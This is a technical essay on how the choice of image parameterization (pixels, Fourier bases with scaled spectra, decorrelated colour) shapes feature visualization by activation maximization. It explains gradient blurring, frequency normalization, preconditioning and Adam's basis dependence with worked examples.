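# Image parameterizations in feature visualization, from Fourier bases and decorrelated colour to phase-only optimization

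## Optimizing an image to excite a unit, and the choice of variables

Feature visualization is a way to find out what a part of an image-recognition network responds to. A program starts with a picture of random noise and adjusts it step by step until that part responds strongly, and a person then looks at the result. In the 1950s, the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel did something similar by hand. They showed a cat one image after another while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) begin their survey of the method, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, with that experiment. They also give a reason to synthesize pictures rather than search existing photographs. If a unit fires at a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether the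 unit responds to the bird or the branch.

A synthesized picture depends both on the network and on which numbers the program adjusts. The colour values of the pixels are a poor choice, even though they are the obvious one.

### The objective and the noise

An image network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a large set of numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer below, and in a classifier the last layer gives one score per class. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to pick one of these numbers and look for the input that makes it as large as possible. They called this activation maximization:

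$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image as a vector of pixel values, and $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit with the network's weights held fixed. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the length of this vector. Without such a limit, the problem may have no maximum, because a first-layer unit's input is a weighted sum of pixels and increasing the contrast can raise it indefinitely. With the limit, the best input for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its weights.

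For deeper units there is no formula for the answer, and the usual method is gradient ascent,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. The gradient comes from backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, except that it now changes the input and leaves the weights alone.

The function $a$ need not be a single unit. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly used whole channels (a channel is one detector applied at every position in the image). For classes, they preferred the raw score to the probability computed from it, because probabilities gave worse images in their experience. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to reduce the evidence for other classes, though they note that the probability may simply be harder to optimize.

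Erhan and colleagues used small networks, with inputs of 28 × 28 pixels (handwritten digits) or 12 × 12 (patches of natural scenes). When they ran the ascent from nine random starting images, most runs produced roughly the same pattern. The method works less well on larger networks trained on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues show the result of using gradient ascent on pixels to maximize the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard classifier of the early 2010s. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained speckle.

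Tuning the step size does not fix this. Olah and colleagues report that a long run usually brings out some of what the unit detects, but buried under high-frequency patterns, which alternate over a pixel or a few. They do not claim to fully know why, but they mainly suspect strided convolutions and pooling. In these operations a layer skips positions or merges neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard in the gradient when it passes back through them. They also see a close relation to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person hardly notices but the network's answer changes. Eight years later, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still lists the noise among the field's central challenges.

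### Penalties, constraints and changes of variables

There are three different things one can do about the speckle, and the literature often files them all under "regularization".

A penalty changes the objective to $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ is large for unwanted images and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels; *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) still gives it as the standard example. Blurring the image slightly at every step also acts as a penalty, as Olah and colleagues point out, because it suppresses each frequency at its own rate. Both methods wear away real edges along with noise, because an edge is also a large difference between neighbouring pixels. The best image under the new objective is a compromise between high activation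 and a low penalty, and it depends on the $\lambda$ one chooses.

A constraint limits the images the program can reach without changing the objective. The fixed norm in the 2009 definition is a mild constraint, and a generator network is a much stronger one. Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The program then searches over codes, so it can find only images the generator can produce. These pictures look far better, but a realistic picture is weaker evidence about the network under study when it comes from a generator, because it may be unclear whether the realism came from that network or from the generator.

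A change of variables does neither. The program adjusts some other list of numbers $\theta$, a differentiable map $g$ turns them into an image, and the network sees $x = g(\theta)$. This map is the parameterization. The objective becomes $a(g(\theta))$, and the chain rule carries the gradient back one stage further:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

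If $g$ can produce every image, the change of variables does not affect any image's score or which image scores highest.

In practice the result can look completely different, because gradient ascent does not find the best image. It goes uphill from where it starts, for as many steps as one has patience for, and "uphill" depends on the coordinates. Take a map of a mountain and stretch it from east to west: the steepest direction on the stretched map is no longer the steepest direction on the ground. Someone who always walks in the direction the map shows as steepest will take another route, and may end on another peak. (When $g$ is linear, the change is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix, which the optimization literature calls preconditioning.)

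A parameterization can be both a change of variables and a constraint. The generator, for example, is a map $g$ from adjustable numbers to images, but it also acts as a constraint because its output covers only a small part of image space. The first question about any parameterization is therefore which images it can produce, and the second is how it changes the path optimization takes to reach them.

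One more technique belongs here because almost everyone combines it with the others. Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating, scaling or cropping the image at random before each step, so that the program in effect maximizes an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big],$$

over random transformations $\tau$. A speckle that excites the unit only when it sits on exactly the right pixels scores badly on average, while an eye or a wheel survives a small shift. Even small transformations help a good deal, according to Olah and colleagues. Strictly speaking this alters the objective and not the variables, and it makes comparisons awkward: when a picture made with a new parameterization and with random shifts looks clean, part of the credit may belong to the shifts.

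### Waves in place of pixels

Most of the useful changes of variables start from the Fourier transform. A grey image of $N$ pixels is a list of $N$ numbers, one for the brightness at each place. The two-dimensional Fourier transform describes the same image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of smooth parallel stripes that covers the whole picture:

$$x(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k z(k)\, e^{2\pi i\, k\cdot p}.$$

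Here $p$ is a pixel's position and $k = (k_1, k_2)$ identifies the wave. The direction of $k$ is the direction in which the stripes repeat, and its length $f$ is the spatial frequency, in cycles per pixel. A wave with $f = 0.01$ takes a hundred pixels to go from light to dark and back. The highest-frequency horizontal wave has $f = 0.5$ and alternates at every pixel, roughly like the speckle.

Each coefficient $z(k)$ is a complex number $a + ib$ that describes one wave. Its magnitude, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, is the wave's strength. Its phase, the angle of $a+ib$ in the complex plane, determines where the light stripes fall. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, which depends on their phases. In an image that combines the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another, people generally recognize the photograph that supplied the phases.

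The transform is linear and invertible. In a real-valued image, the coefficients for the waves $k$ and $-k$ are complex conjugates, so $z$ has as many free numbers as the image has pixels. A program can therefore adjust $z$ directly and use the inverse transform to produce the image, which is how *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* sets up the problem. This changes the variables but not the set of possible images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) adds a constraint by fixing the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and leaving only the phases free.

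For *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (1987), Field photographed six outdoor scenes in England and Greece, without buildings or roads, and computed their Fourier transforms. The scenes looked very different, but in all of them magnitude fell roughly as $1/f$, so doubling the frequency halved the magnitude. Power, the square of magnitude, therefore fell roughly as $1/f^2$. The sample was small, and Field noted exceptions such as a field of grass or the night sky. More thorough measurements have since put the exponent for power at about 1.8 or 1.9, so the rule has held up well as an average for natural images.

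This is to be expected because the world has no preferred viewing distance. Moving away from a scene shifts all its detail to higher frequencies, yet photographs taken from near and far have much the same general character. This requires each octave (each doubling of frequency) to carry the same total power. The number of waves between $f$ and $2f$ is proportional to the area of a ring, so it grows as $f^2$, and the power of each wave must fall as $1/f^2$.

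By contrast, if a program draws every pixel independently, as Erhan and colleagues did for their starting images, all frequencies have the same expected strength, so each octave carries four times the power of the one below it. Most of the picture's energy is therefore in its finest detail before the ascent begins.

### Correlation and whitening

The pixel counterpart of the $1/f$ rule is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same value. The red, green and blue values of a single pixel are also usually similar, since brighter light raises all three. Covariance measures how such quantities vary together. For two quantities $u$ and $v$ with mean zero, it is the average of their product, $\mathbb{E}[uv]$, which is zero when they are uncorrelated. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix $C$ of a collection of images contains the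 covariance of every pair of pixels.

Whitening is a linear change of variables after which every covariance between different variables is zero and every variance is one. Two pixels are enough to show it. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are neighbours, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. Take

$$s = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad d = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variables $s$ and $d$ have zero covariance and variances of 1.9 and 0.1, so dividing $s$ by $\sqrt{1.9}$ and $d$ by $\sqrt{0.1}$ whitens them. In the reverse direction, a one-unit change in the whitened sum moves the image by about 1.38, while the same change in the whitened difference moves it by only 0.32. A program that changes both whitened variables by equal amounts will therefore alter what the pixels have in common more than four times as much as it alters the contrast between them.

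The sum and difference are also, up to scale, the Fourier transform of a two-pixel image, and this generalizes. Suppose the covariance of two pixels depends only on the displacement between them and not on where in the picture they lie, so that $C(p,q) = c(p-q)$. Applying $C$ to an image $v$ then gives

$$(Cv)(p) = \sum_q c(p-q)\,v(q),$$

which is a convolution: every pixel becomes the same weighted sum of its surroundings. The convolution theorem says that convolving two images multiplies their Fourier coefficients, wave by wave. So $C$, which mixes all the pixels together, does no mixing of waves at all. It multiplies each one by its own number $\hat c(k)$, the Fourier transform of $c$. One can check this on the coefficients of images whose mean has been subtracted. Writing $r = p - q$, and a bar for the complex conjugate,

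$$\mathbb{E}\big[z(k)\,\overline{z(l)}\big] = \sum_{r} c(r)\,e^{-2\pi i\,k\cdot r}\;\sum_q e^{-2\pi i\,(k-l)\cdot q}.$$

The terms of the last sum are evenly spaced over a whole number of turns around a circle, so they cancel unless $k = l$, in which case the sum is $N$. Different waves are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of each is its average power, $N\hat c(k)$. Dividing each coefficient by its typical magnitude whitens the image. For photographs, this means multiplying each coefficient by roughly $f$.

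The calculation treats the image as wrapping around, with its left edge next to its right, which real photographs do not do. It makes the coefficients uncorrelated, which is slightly weaker than the independence claimed by Olah and colleagues, who give the convolution argument in a note. Uncorrelated variables are guaranteed to be independent only if the data are jointly Gaussian, and photographs are not. (If they were, the alignment of the phases would not matter and there would be no edges.) The transform also works within one colour channel at a time, so the correlation between red, green and blue remains and needs separate treatment.

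### Four effects of a parameterization

In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) give four reasons why the choice of variables matters even when the objective stays the same. A good parameterization can make the optimization easier, as preconditioning does in other fields, so the program gets further in the same number of steps. It can change the sizes of the basins of attraction (the regions of starting points that lead to the same local optimum), and so change which optimum a random start is likely to reach. It can constrain the result, if it can represent only some of the possible images. And it can let the program optimize another kind of object, such as the texture of a three-dimensional model, while the network receives only rendered views of it.

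This list narrows down the possible explanations. For example, Fourier coefficients can express every image that pixels can, and the object is still a flat picture, so if they give cleaner results under the same objective, the cause must be easier optimization, altered basins or both. These two are hard to tell apart because, when the program stops, a run that has settled in a different optimum can look the same as one still moving slowly toward the old optimum.

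## Smoothed gradients and why preconditioning suppresses noise without a penalty

Two people tried to reduce speckle in the images by filtering the gradient before anyone described the speckle as depending on the choice of variables to optimize. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues credit Audun Øygard with blurring the gradient (2015) and Alexander Mordvintsev with normalizing its frequencies (2016). Filtering the gradient is less intuitive than filtering the image, and the difference between the two explains most of what follows.

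### Blurring the image and blurring the gradient

A Gaussian blur replaces every pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off over a distance $\sigma$. This is a convolution, so it acts on each wave separately and multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by

$$b(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 2.5$ pixels, a wave with $f = 0.01$ keeps about 99% of its strength and a wave with $f = 0.1$ keeps 29%.

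Suppose the program blurs the gradient and then adds it to the image. If the network keeps pushing a wave in the same direction with strength $g$, the wave grows by $\eta b g$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size, and it never stops growing. Now suppose the program adds the raw gradient and blurs the whole image afterwards. The blur hits the newest contribution once, the one before it twice, and so on back to the start, so the wave approaches

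$$\eta g\,(b + b^2 + b^3 + \dots) = \eta g\,\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

With image blurring, the wave with $f = 0.1$ levels off at $0.41\,\eta g$ and the wave with $f = 0.01$ at about $80\,\eta g$, a ratio of nearly 200. With gradient blurring, the same two waves reach $29\,\eta g$ and $99\,\eta g$ after a hundred steps, a ratio of 3.4.

The penalty that image blurring amounts to is easy to write down. Let $z$ be a wave's coefficient in the image and $g$ its coefficient in the gradient. One step turns $z$ into $b(z + \eta g)$, so the wave comes to rest when $g = \frac{1-b}{\eta b}\,z$. The same condition holds at a maximum of

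$$a(x) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{1-b_k}{\eta\, b_k}\,|z_k|^2,$$

which is the original score minus an L2 penalty (a weighted sum of squares) whose weight rises steeply with frequency. Halving the step size doubles the penalty, because the program then blurs twice as often for the same amount of climbing.

No such expression exists for a blurred gradient. Olah and colleagues doubt that blurring the gradient is a regularizer, because it resists high frequencies but still lets them form when the gradient consistently pushes for them.

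Their credit to Øygard needs a correction, or at least a footnote, because Øygard's notebook *deepdraw mixing classes* blurs the image rather than the gradient. The notebook draws classes from GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 image classifier. At each step, the code divides the gradient by its mean absolute value, adds it to the image, clips the result to the valid range of colours and then applies the blur. The width of the blur, $\sigma$, shrinks from 2.5 to 0.78 pixels over the first 190 steps. After two enlargements of 20% and another 310 steps, $\sigma$ is about 0.3, where the blur has very little effect. The blur therefore acts as a heavy penalty while broad shapes form, but only a light one by the time details do.

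*Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Øygard's own account, also describes blurring between iterations and calls it equivalent to a smoothness prior. Mike Tyka, in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), credits Øygard and Kyle McDonald with using filters as image regularizers. Øygard's code was based on McDonald's modifications and Google's DeepDream program, according to its description, *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*. Either the credit for gradient blurring is imprecise, or an earlier version of the code worked differently.

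### Equal strength for every octave

The notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* contains Mordvintsev's whole method. It starts from a grey image with a little noise, 224 pixels on a side, and tries to raise the average activation of one channel. Plain gradient ascent at several image sizes gives pictures made mostly of high frequencies. Mordvintsev considers adding a smoothness prior, which would in effect blur the image a little at every iteration to give the low frequencies time to develop. Because this takes more iterations, Mordvintsev proposes boosting the low frequencies of the gradient instead.

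The program uses a Laplacian pyramid to split the gradient into bands of detail. It blurs the gradient with a 5 × 5 filter, keeps every second row and column, enlarges this small copy back to full size and subtracts it from the original, which leaves the finest detail. It then repeats the process on each smaller copy, for four rounds in all, producing four bands, each about an octave wide, and a coarse remainder. The program divides each of the five by its own root-mean-square value, so that all have the same typical magnitude, adds them back together and takes a step in the resulting direction. Ten such steps at each of three image sizes are enough for a smooth picture.

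Equal strength per band may look right because photographs carry roughly the same power in every octave, following the $1/f$ rule. Mordvintsev's normalization gives each *step* roughly the same property, whatever gradient the network returned. The notebook doesn't offer this explanation.

Unlike a blur, which always multiplies a given frequency by the same number, the pyramid divides each band by an amount that depends on the current gradient. A band whose gradient is a thousand times too weak therefore gets a push a thousand times larger. For the same reason, the steps don't shrink as the ascent nears a peak, but this matters little in a run that stops after thirty steps. Olah and colleagues accordingly call the method a kind of adaptive learning rate. In their contribution statement, they credit Mordvintsev with discovering the radical effect of normalizing gradient frequencies, and Olah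 with then reframing it as adaptive gradient descent in a different basis. The original form has stayed in use too. *Note on Feature Visualization* describes the same normalization inside MATLAB's DeepDream function.

### From a filtered gradient to new variables

Olah's reframing rests on three lines of algebra. Let the image be $x = A\theta$, where $A$ is a fixed square matrix and $\theta$ is the list of numbers the program adjusts. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $A^\top \nabla a(x)$. A step of plain gradient ascent gives

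$$\theta' = \theta + \eta A^\top \nabla a(x),$$

and multiplying both sides by $A$ shows what happens to the image:

$$x' = x + \eta\, A A^\top \nabla a(x).$$

Optimizing the pixels directly and multiplying the gradient by $AA^\top$ would therefore give the same update. If both versions start from the same image, they produce the same image at every step.

Conversely, every fixed positive definite preconditioner $P$ is equivalent to a change of variables, because $P$ has a square root, a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = P$. For a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$, the square root is a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma/\sqrt 2$. Blurring the gradient with a width of 2.5 pixels is therefore the same as optimizing a hidden, sharper image and showing the network a copy blurred with a width of 1.8 pixels.

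For Fourier variables, $A$ multiplies each coefficient by a scale $s_k$ and then applies the inverse transform. The matrix $AA^\top$ therefore multiplies each wave of the gradient by a gain of $s_k^2$, up to a constant shared by all waves, which the step size absorbs. The scale is squared because it acts twice. Compared with a variable of scale 1, a variable of scale 4 moves the image four times as far per unit change. The score is therefore four times as sensitive to it, and a gradient step changes it four times as much, so the image moves 16 times as far. Scales that fall as $1/f$, like the magnitudes in photographs, give gains that fall as $1/f^2$.

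Preconditioning with an invertible $A$ doesn't move any optimum. Each image keeps the same score and the same neighbours, so every local maximum remains a local maximum of the same height. With small enough steps, the optimizer also never lowers the score, because the slope along its path is $\nabla a^\top AA^\top \nabla a = \|A^\top\nabla a\|^2$, which cannot be negative.

Even an invertible blur can act much like a constraint. With $\sigma = 2.5$, the theoretical gain of a wave that alternates at every pixel is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. A program that blurs its gradient this heavily can in principle reach any image, but in practice it leaves the finest waves almost unchanged.

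### How noise disappears when no optimum has moved

Preconditioning leaves every noisy optimum in place with the same score, yet the pictures come out clean. There are several possible reasons, which are easiest to see in small examples with one low-frequency wave and one high-frequency wave.

If the gradient is 1 on the low wave and 3 on the high one, a typical imbalance in the pixel basis, a single step of plain ascent changes the image in the ratio 1 to 3. Energy goes as the square, so the high wave accounts for 90% of the energy of the change. With scales of 4 and 1, the gains are 16 and 1, and the image changes in the ratio 16 to 3. The high wave's share of the energy drops to about 3%. The pixel gradient is still larger on the high wave, and the step still goes uphill. The scales change only how distance is measured, and therefore which direction is steepest.

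One step does not settle where a long run ends up. Suppose the score has a single, rounded peak,

$$a(u,v) = -\tfrac12 (u-u^*)^2 - \tfrac12 (v-v^*)^2,$$

where $u$ is the strength of the low wave, $v$ that of the high wave, and $(u^*, v^*)$ the best image. With gains of 16 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the remaining error in $u$ by $1 - 0.05\cdot 16 = 0.2$ and the error in $v$ by $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. After ten steps the low wave is within a ten-millionth of its starting error. The high wave still has $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of its error left. Someone who stops here sees a smooth picture and may well conclude that the method removes noise. In fact the noise is on its way, and after ninety steps 99% of it has arrived.

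This example also shows that preconditioning is not automatically faster, since in the pixel basis a learning rate of 1 would reach this peak in one step. The gains help if they compensate for differences in curvature. If the score were 16 times as curved along the high wave as along the low one, gains of 1 on the high wave and 16 on the low one would make both errors shrink at the same rate. Plain ascent would need small steps to avoid overshooting on the high wave, so it would progress slowly along the low one. Olah and colleagues report that images in the decorrelated basis "develop faster", which suggests that real networks are closer to this second case. They add that differences in hyperparameters make fair comparisons hard.

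A change of destination requires more than one place to go. Take a score with two equal peaks, such as

$$a(u,v) = \tfrac12(u^2+v^2) - \tfrac14(u^4+v^4) - u^2v^2.$$

Ignoring mirror images with negative signs, one peak is at $(1,0)$, a purely low-frequency image, and the other is at $(0,1)$, a purely high-frequency one. Both have height ¼. Because of the last term, whichever wave gets ahead suppresses the other. Plain ascent with small steps from $(0.1, 0.3)$, a faint image with more fine detail than coarse, goes to $(0,1)$ because the high-frequency wave stays ahead. With gains of 16 and 1, the low-frequency wave overtakes it within a few steps and the ascent ends at $(1,0)$. More steps would change nothing in either case. The preconditioner has changed the basins of attraction, so fewer starting points now lead to the high-frequency peak, which hasn't moved.

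The two peaks needn't even be separate. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, studied problems in which the optima form a continuous flat set, such as fitting a linear model with more weights than data points. Gradient descent ends at the optimum nearest to its starting point in ordinary distance. Descent in a quadratic norm, which is the same thing as descent with a fixed preconditioner, ends at the optimum nearest in *that* norm. For a Fourier basis with scales $s_k$, this means that among all equally good images the program finds the one that minimizes

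$$\sum_k \frac{|z_k - z_k^{(0)}|^2}{s_k^2},$$

where $z^{(0)}$ is the starting image. This has the form of the frequency-weighted penalty that comes from blurring an image, except that nobody put it into the objective and it only breaks ties.

For example, suppose a unit reaches its target for any image with $u + 3v = 10$, and the loss is the squared distance from that target. Starting from zero, plain gradient descent stops at $u = 1$, $v = 3$. With gains of 16 on $u$ and 1 on $v$, it stops at $u = 6.4$, $v = 1.2$. Both solutions have zero loss, so neither run moves toward the other.

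Many visualization objectives have no finite target, which makes the optimization path matter even more. For a first-layer unit with weights $w$, plain ascent grows the image in the direction of $w$, which is the right answer. Preconditioned ascent grows it in the direction of $AA^\top w$, with the fine detail weakened. If the unit detects fine stripes, the smooth image is misleading.

The equivalence between preconditioners and parameterizations assumes the same starting image, an assumption that often goes unnoticed. If a program starts from random noise in $\theta$, with every variable of the same typical size, the waves in its first image already have strengths proportional to $s_k$. In the example with two peaks, scales of 4 and 1 would turn a start of $(0.1, 0.1)$ in $\theta$ into an image with $u = 0.4$ and $v = 0.1$. Even plain ascent on pixels would reach the smooth peak from there.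 Some of a parameterization's effect may therefore come from its starting image.

### Adam and the choice of basis

All of this assumed plain gradient ascent, which people don't usually use. Olah and colleagues made their images with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.05 for 2,560 steps, and Lucent, a PyTorch library for feature visualization, uses the same optimizer and learning rate by default.

Adam keeps two running averages for every variable, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A variable with a large gradient and one with a tiny gradient therefore move at about the same speed, as long as each gradient keeps its sign. If Adam had no memory, the rule would reduce to

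$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\theta a),$$

so every variable would go up or down by exactly $\eta$. Theorists often study this version, because it is much easier to analyse. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that the two behave very similarly on the classification task they examined.

Adam's division cancels one of the two factors of $s_k$. A larger scale still makes the score more sensitive to a variable, but Adam normalizes that sensitivity away, leaving only the factor from converting $\theta$ to the image. The image step is therefore roughly proportional to $s_k$ rather than $s_k^2$, and it no longer depends on the gradient's size. In the first example, with gradients of 1 and 3 and scales of 4 and 1, the image steps are in the ratio 4 to 1 under Adam, compared with 16 to 3 under plain ascent.

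Scales that fall as $1/f$ thus produce steps whose magnitudes also fall as $1/f$, which gives the steps equal power in every octave. Mordvintsev's pyramid had nearly the same effect by a different method.

The change of basis also matters in its own right when the optimizer is Adam, though not with plain gradient ascent. A Fourier transform without any scales is, up to a constant, a rotation of image space, for which $AA^\top$ is the identity. Plain gradient ascent therefore goes through exactly the same images on unscaled Fourier coefficients as on pixels, and all the benefit has to come from the scales. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) explains that rotating the loss landscape rotates the path of gradient descent with it, but can completely change Adam's path. In the paper's experiments on network training, Adam converged much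 more slowly on a rotated loss than on the original one.

The pixel basis suits it poorly. In this basis, the memoryless version changes every colour value by the same amount, up or down. This is the steepest direction in the L∞ norm, which measures the size of a change by the largest change to any single colour value. If no value may move by more than $\eta$, the score rises fastest when all of them move by $\eta$. Olah and colleagues compare the steepest directions for one objective under three measures of distance. The L∞ direction has more high-frequency content than the ordinary gradient, and the decorrelated direction has less.

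A one-dimensional example shows one reason. If the gradient is a smooth sine wave, its sign is a square wave that jumps between $+1$ and $-1$, and about 19% of a square wave's energy lies at frequencies three or more times the original. Taking signs also regulates speckle less, because it amplifies noise to full strength where the gradient is weak and noisy.

When a comparison uses Adam in both bases, some of the improvement from switching from pixels to Fourier coefficients may come from avoiding the harm Adam does in the pixel basis. A comparison using plain gradient ascent would not include that part of the improvement.

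Theory only partly supports extending the L∞ picture beyond a single step. For a linear classifier on separable data with an exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm tends toward the classifier with the widest margin in that norm. DePavia and colleagues cite a matching result for Adam, which approaches the maximum L∞ margin with a suitable learning rate. In problems with a finite target, however, steepest descent in a general norm need not reach the optimum nearest its starting point in that norm, even with infinitesimal steps. Gunasekar and colleagues also showed that the end point of AdaGrad, a close relative of Adam, depends on the starting point and step size. L∞ ascent therefore describes Adam's steps in the pixel basis well, but it is a poor basis for predicting the final image.

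DePavia and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that the choice of basis can change the solution Adam reaches, not only its speed. They trained small two-layer networks to separate two classes of points in a plane, where the best boundary is bent. Adam produced a bent boundary, while gradient descent produced a straight one. When they rotated the data by $\pi/32$, less than six degrees, Adam also produced a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's.

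Their remedy was to run Adam in the eigenvector basis of the average outer product of the gradient with itself. If the correlation between the gradients at two pixels depended only on their displacement, the Fourier waves would be eigenvectors of this matrix, by the convolution argument. Their method would then produce something like the Fourier basis from the gradients alone, without photographs. Strided layers violate this condition somewhat, since their checkerboards treat even and odd pixels differently.

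### Faster, or somewhere else?

Olah and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the preconditioner merely gets us sooner to where ordinary gradient descent would eventually arrive, or changes which local optimum the search falls into. One observation favours the first explanation: ordinary gradient descent seems to keep improving as the number of steps increases exponentially, so it has not converged and is just very slow. Another favours the second: the preconditioner still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when all other regularizers are turned off.

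Neither of these pieces of evidence is decisive, although they seem to conflict. A slow run can be heading towards a different peak, as in the two-peak example. A run with less high frequency may not have had time to develop it, as in the one-peak example.

The same question arises for the weights when training networks, and there the evidence that different optimizers reach different solutions is fairly strong. *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces* (2016) started several optimizers from identical weights and gave them the same batches of data. They ended with similar errors but apparently in different basins, although this evidence came from two-dimensional slices of the loss surface. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent with a version of L-BFGS, which estimates curvature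 and so in effect builds its own preconditioner. The L-BFGS solutions lay in sharper and more isolated minima.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the field neglects the optimizer's effect on the solution because of habits from convex problems, where the optimizer affects only the speed. (Strictly, this is true only when the optimum is unique. Gunasekar's problems, which have flat sets of optima, are also convex.) In one of the paper's tests, a small network learned three image tasks in sequence. It remembered the earlier tasks better when trained with Shampoo, an optimizer whose preconditioner mixes variables, than with Adam's relative AdamW or plain stochastic gradient descent. Its internal representation also occupied fewer dimensions with Shampoo than with the other two, although all three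 runs started from the same point.

But the slowness of plain gradient descent also explains a good deal in that field. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how far plain gradient descent was from the best achievable loss after 2,000 steps. The gap was about 3.6% in an easy case and about 86% in a larger problem with a steeper spectrum. The paper concludes that part of preconditioning's measured advantage comes from the limited number of steps, but does not claim to separate the two effects completely.

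These studies make it plausible that preconditioning changes where optimization ends up in feature visualization, but they don't establish it, because none of them optimized an image. The algebra suggests a cleaner test than running every optimization for longer.

Since an invertible $A$ leaves every optimum in place, one can test whether a clean picture is an optimum by continuing the ascent on its pixels, with plain gradient steps and no other regularizer. The picture will stay clean if it is at an optimum. If speckle appears, the ascent had not yet converged, and the picture's smoothness depended on when the program stopped. High frequencies return in deeper models even with scaled Fourier variables, which is a reason to take this second possibility seriously.

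## The Fourier basis with a scaled spectrum

A change of variables later replaced gradient filtering. The image is represented in a Fourier basis in which each coefficient has a fixed scale, large for low frequencies and small for high ones. *Feature Visualization* introduced this method, arguing that a good first guess for a preconditioner is one that whitens the data, which for photographs means scaling the Fourier coefficients to have equal energy. This is only a guess, because the statistics of photographs don't determine the curvature of the network's score. It worked well enough that Lucid, the TensorFlow library released with the article, uses it by default, as do Lucent and visual, which bring the same code to PyTorch.

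### From random numbers to an image

The GitHub user ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, condensed Lucid's code into one short file. For an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, it computes

$$x = \sigma\!\left(M\cdot\frac14\,\mathcal F^{-1}\!\left[\frac{\sqrt{wh}}{\max\!\big(f,\,1/\max(w,h)\big)^{\alpha}}\;\theta\right]\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of numbers the optimizer adjusts, $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $\alpha$ is the decay power (normally 1), $M$ is a matrix that mixes the three colour channels, and $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid.

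The program first draws every number in $\theta$ at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each wave has two numbers per colour channel, the real and imaginary parts of its coefficient. The program stores only half of the spectrum, since the coefficients for $k$ and $-k$ determine each other in a real-valued image. A 128 × 128 image needs 128 × 65 coefficients per channel, or 16,640 numbers. This is slightly more than its 16,384 pixels because a few waves at the edge of the stored half appear twice. Storing half of the spectrum doesn't restrict the possible images.

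Next, the program divides each coefficient by its frequency, which gives coarse detail more weight than fine detail. The uniform component of the image has frequency zero, so to avoid dividing by zero, the code replaces any frequency below $1/\max(w,h)$ with that value. The uniform component therefore gets the same scale as the longest wave that fits in the image.

The factor $\sqrt{wh}$ partly offsets the scaling in the standard inverse transform, which, as NVIDIA's *Image Inverse FFT* defines it, divides the sum of the waves by the number of pixels, $wh$. The program in effect divides by $\sqrt{wh}$ instead, which preserves the total energy. A random starting image 512 pixels wide then has about 14% more contrast than one 128 pixels wide, whereas without the factor it would have less than a third as much. The factor also keeps the optimization steps similar in size, so one learning rate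 works for images of different sizes.

The code includes no explanation for dividing by 4. The division scales all waves equally, so it doesn't change the balance between coarse and fine detail. It sets the contrast of the starting image and, with Adam, how much the image changes per step. A rough calculation suggests that 4 is a sensible value. Adam's first step changes every variable by the learning rate, 0.05, so in the pixel basis each colour value changes by 0.05 before the sigmoid. In the Fourier basis, on a 128-pixel image, a typical colour value changes by about 0.1 before the colour matrix and about 0.06 after it. The image therefore starts changing at a similar overall rate in both bases, and the main difference is how the change is distributed across waves.

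The colour matrix then converts three uncorrelated colour variables into red, green and blue. The sigmoid maps each value to between 0 and 1, which limits the contrast, as the fixed norm did in the 2009 definition of activation maximization.

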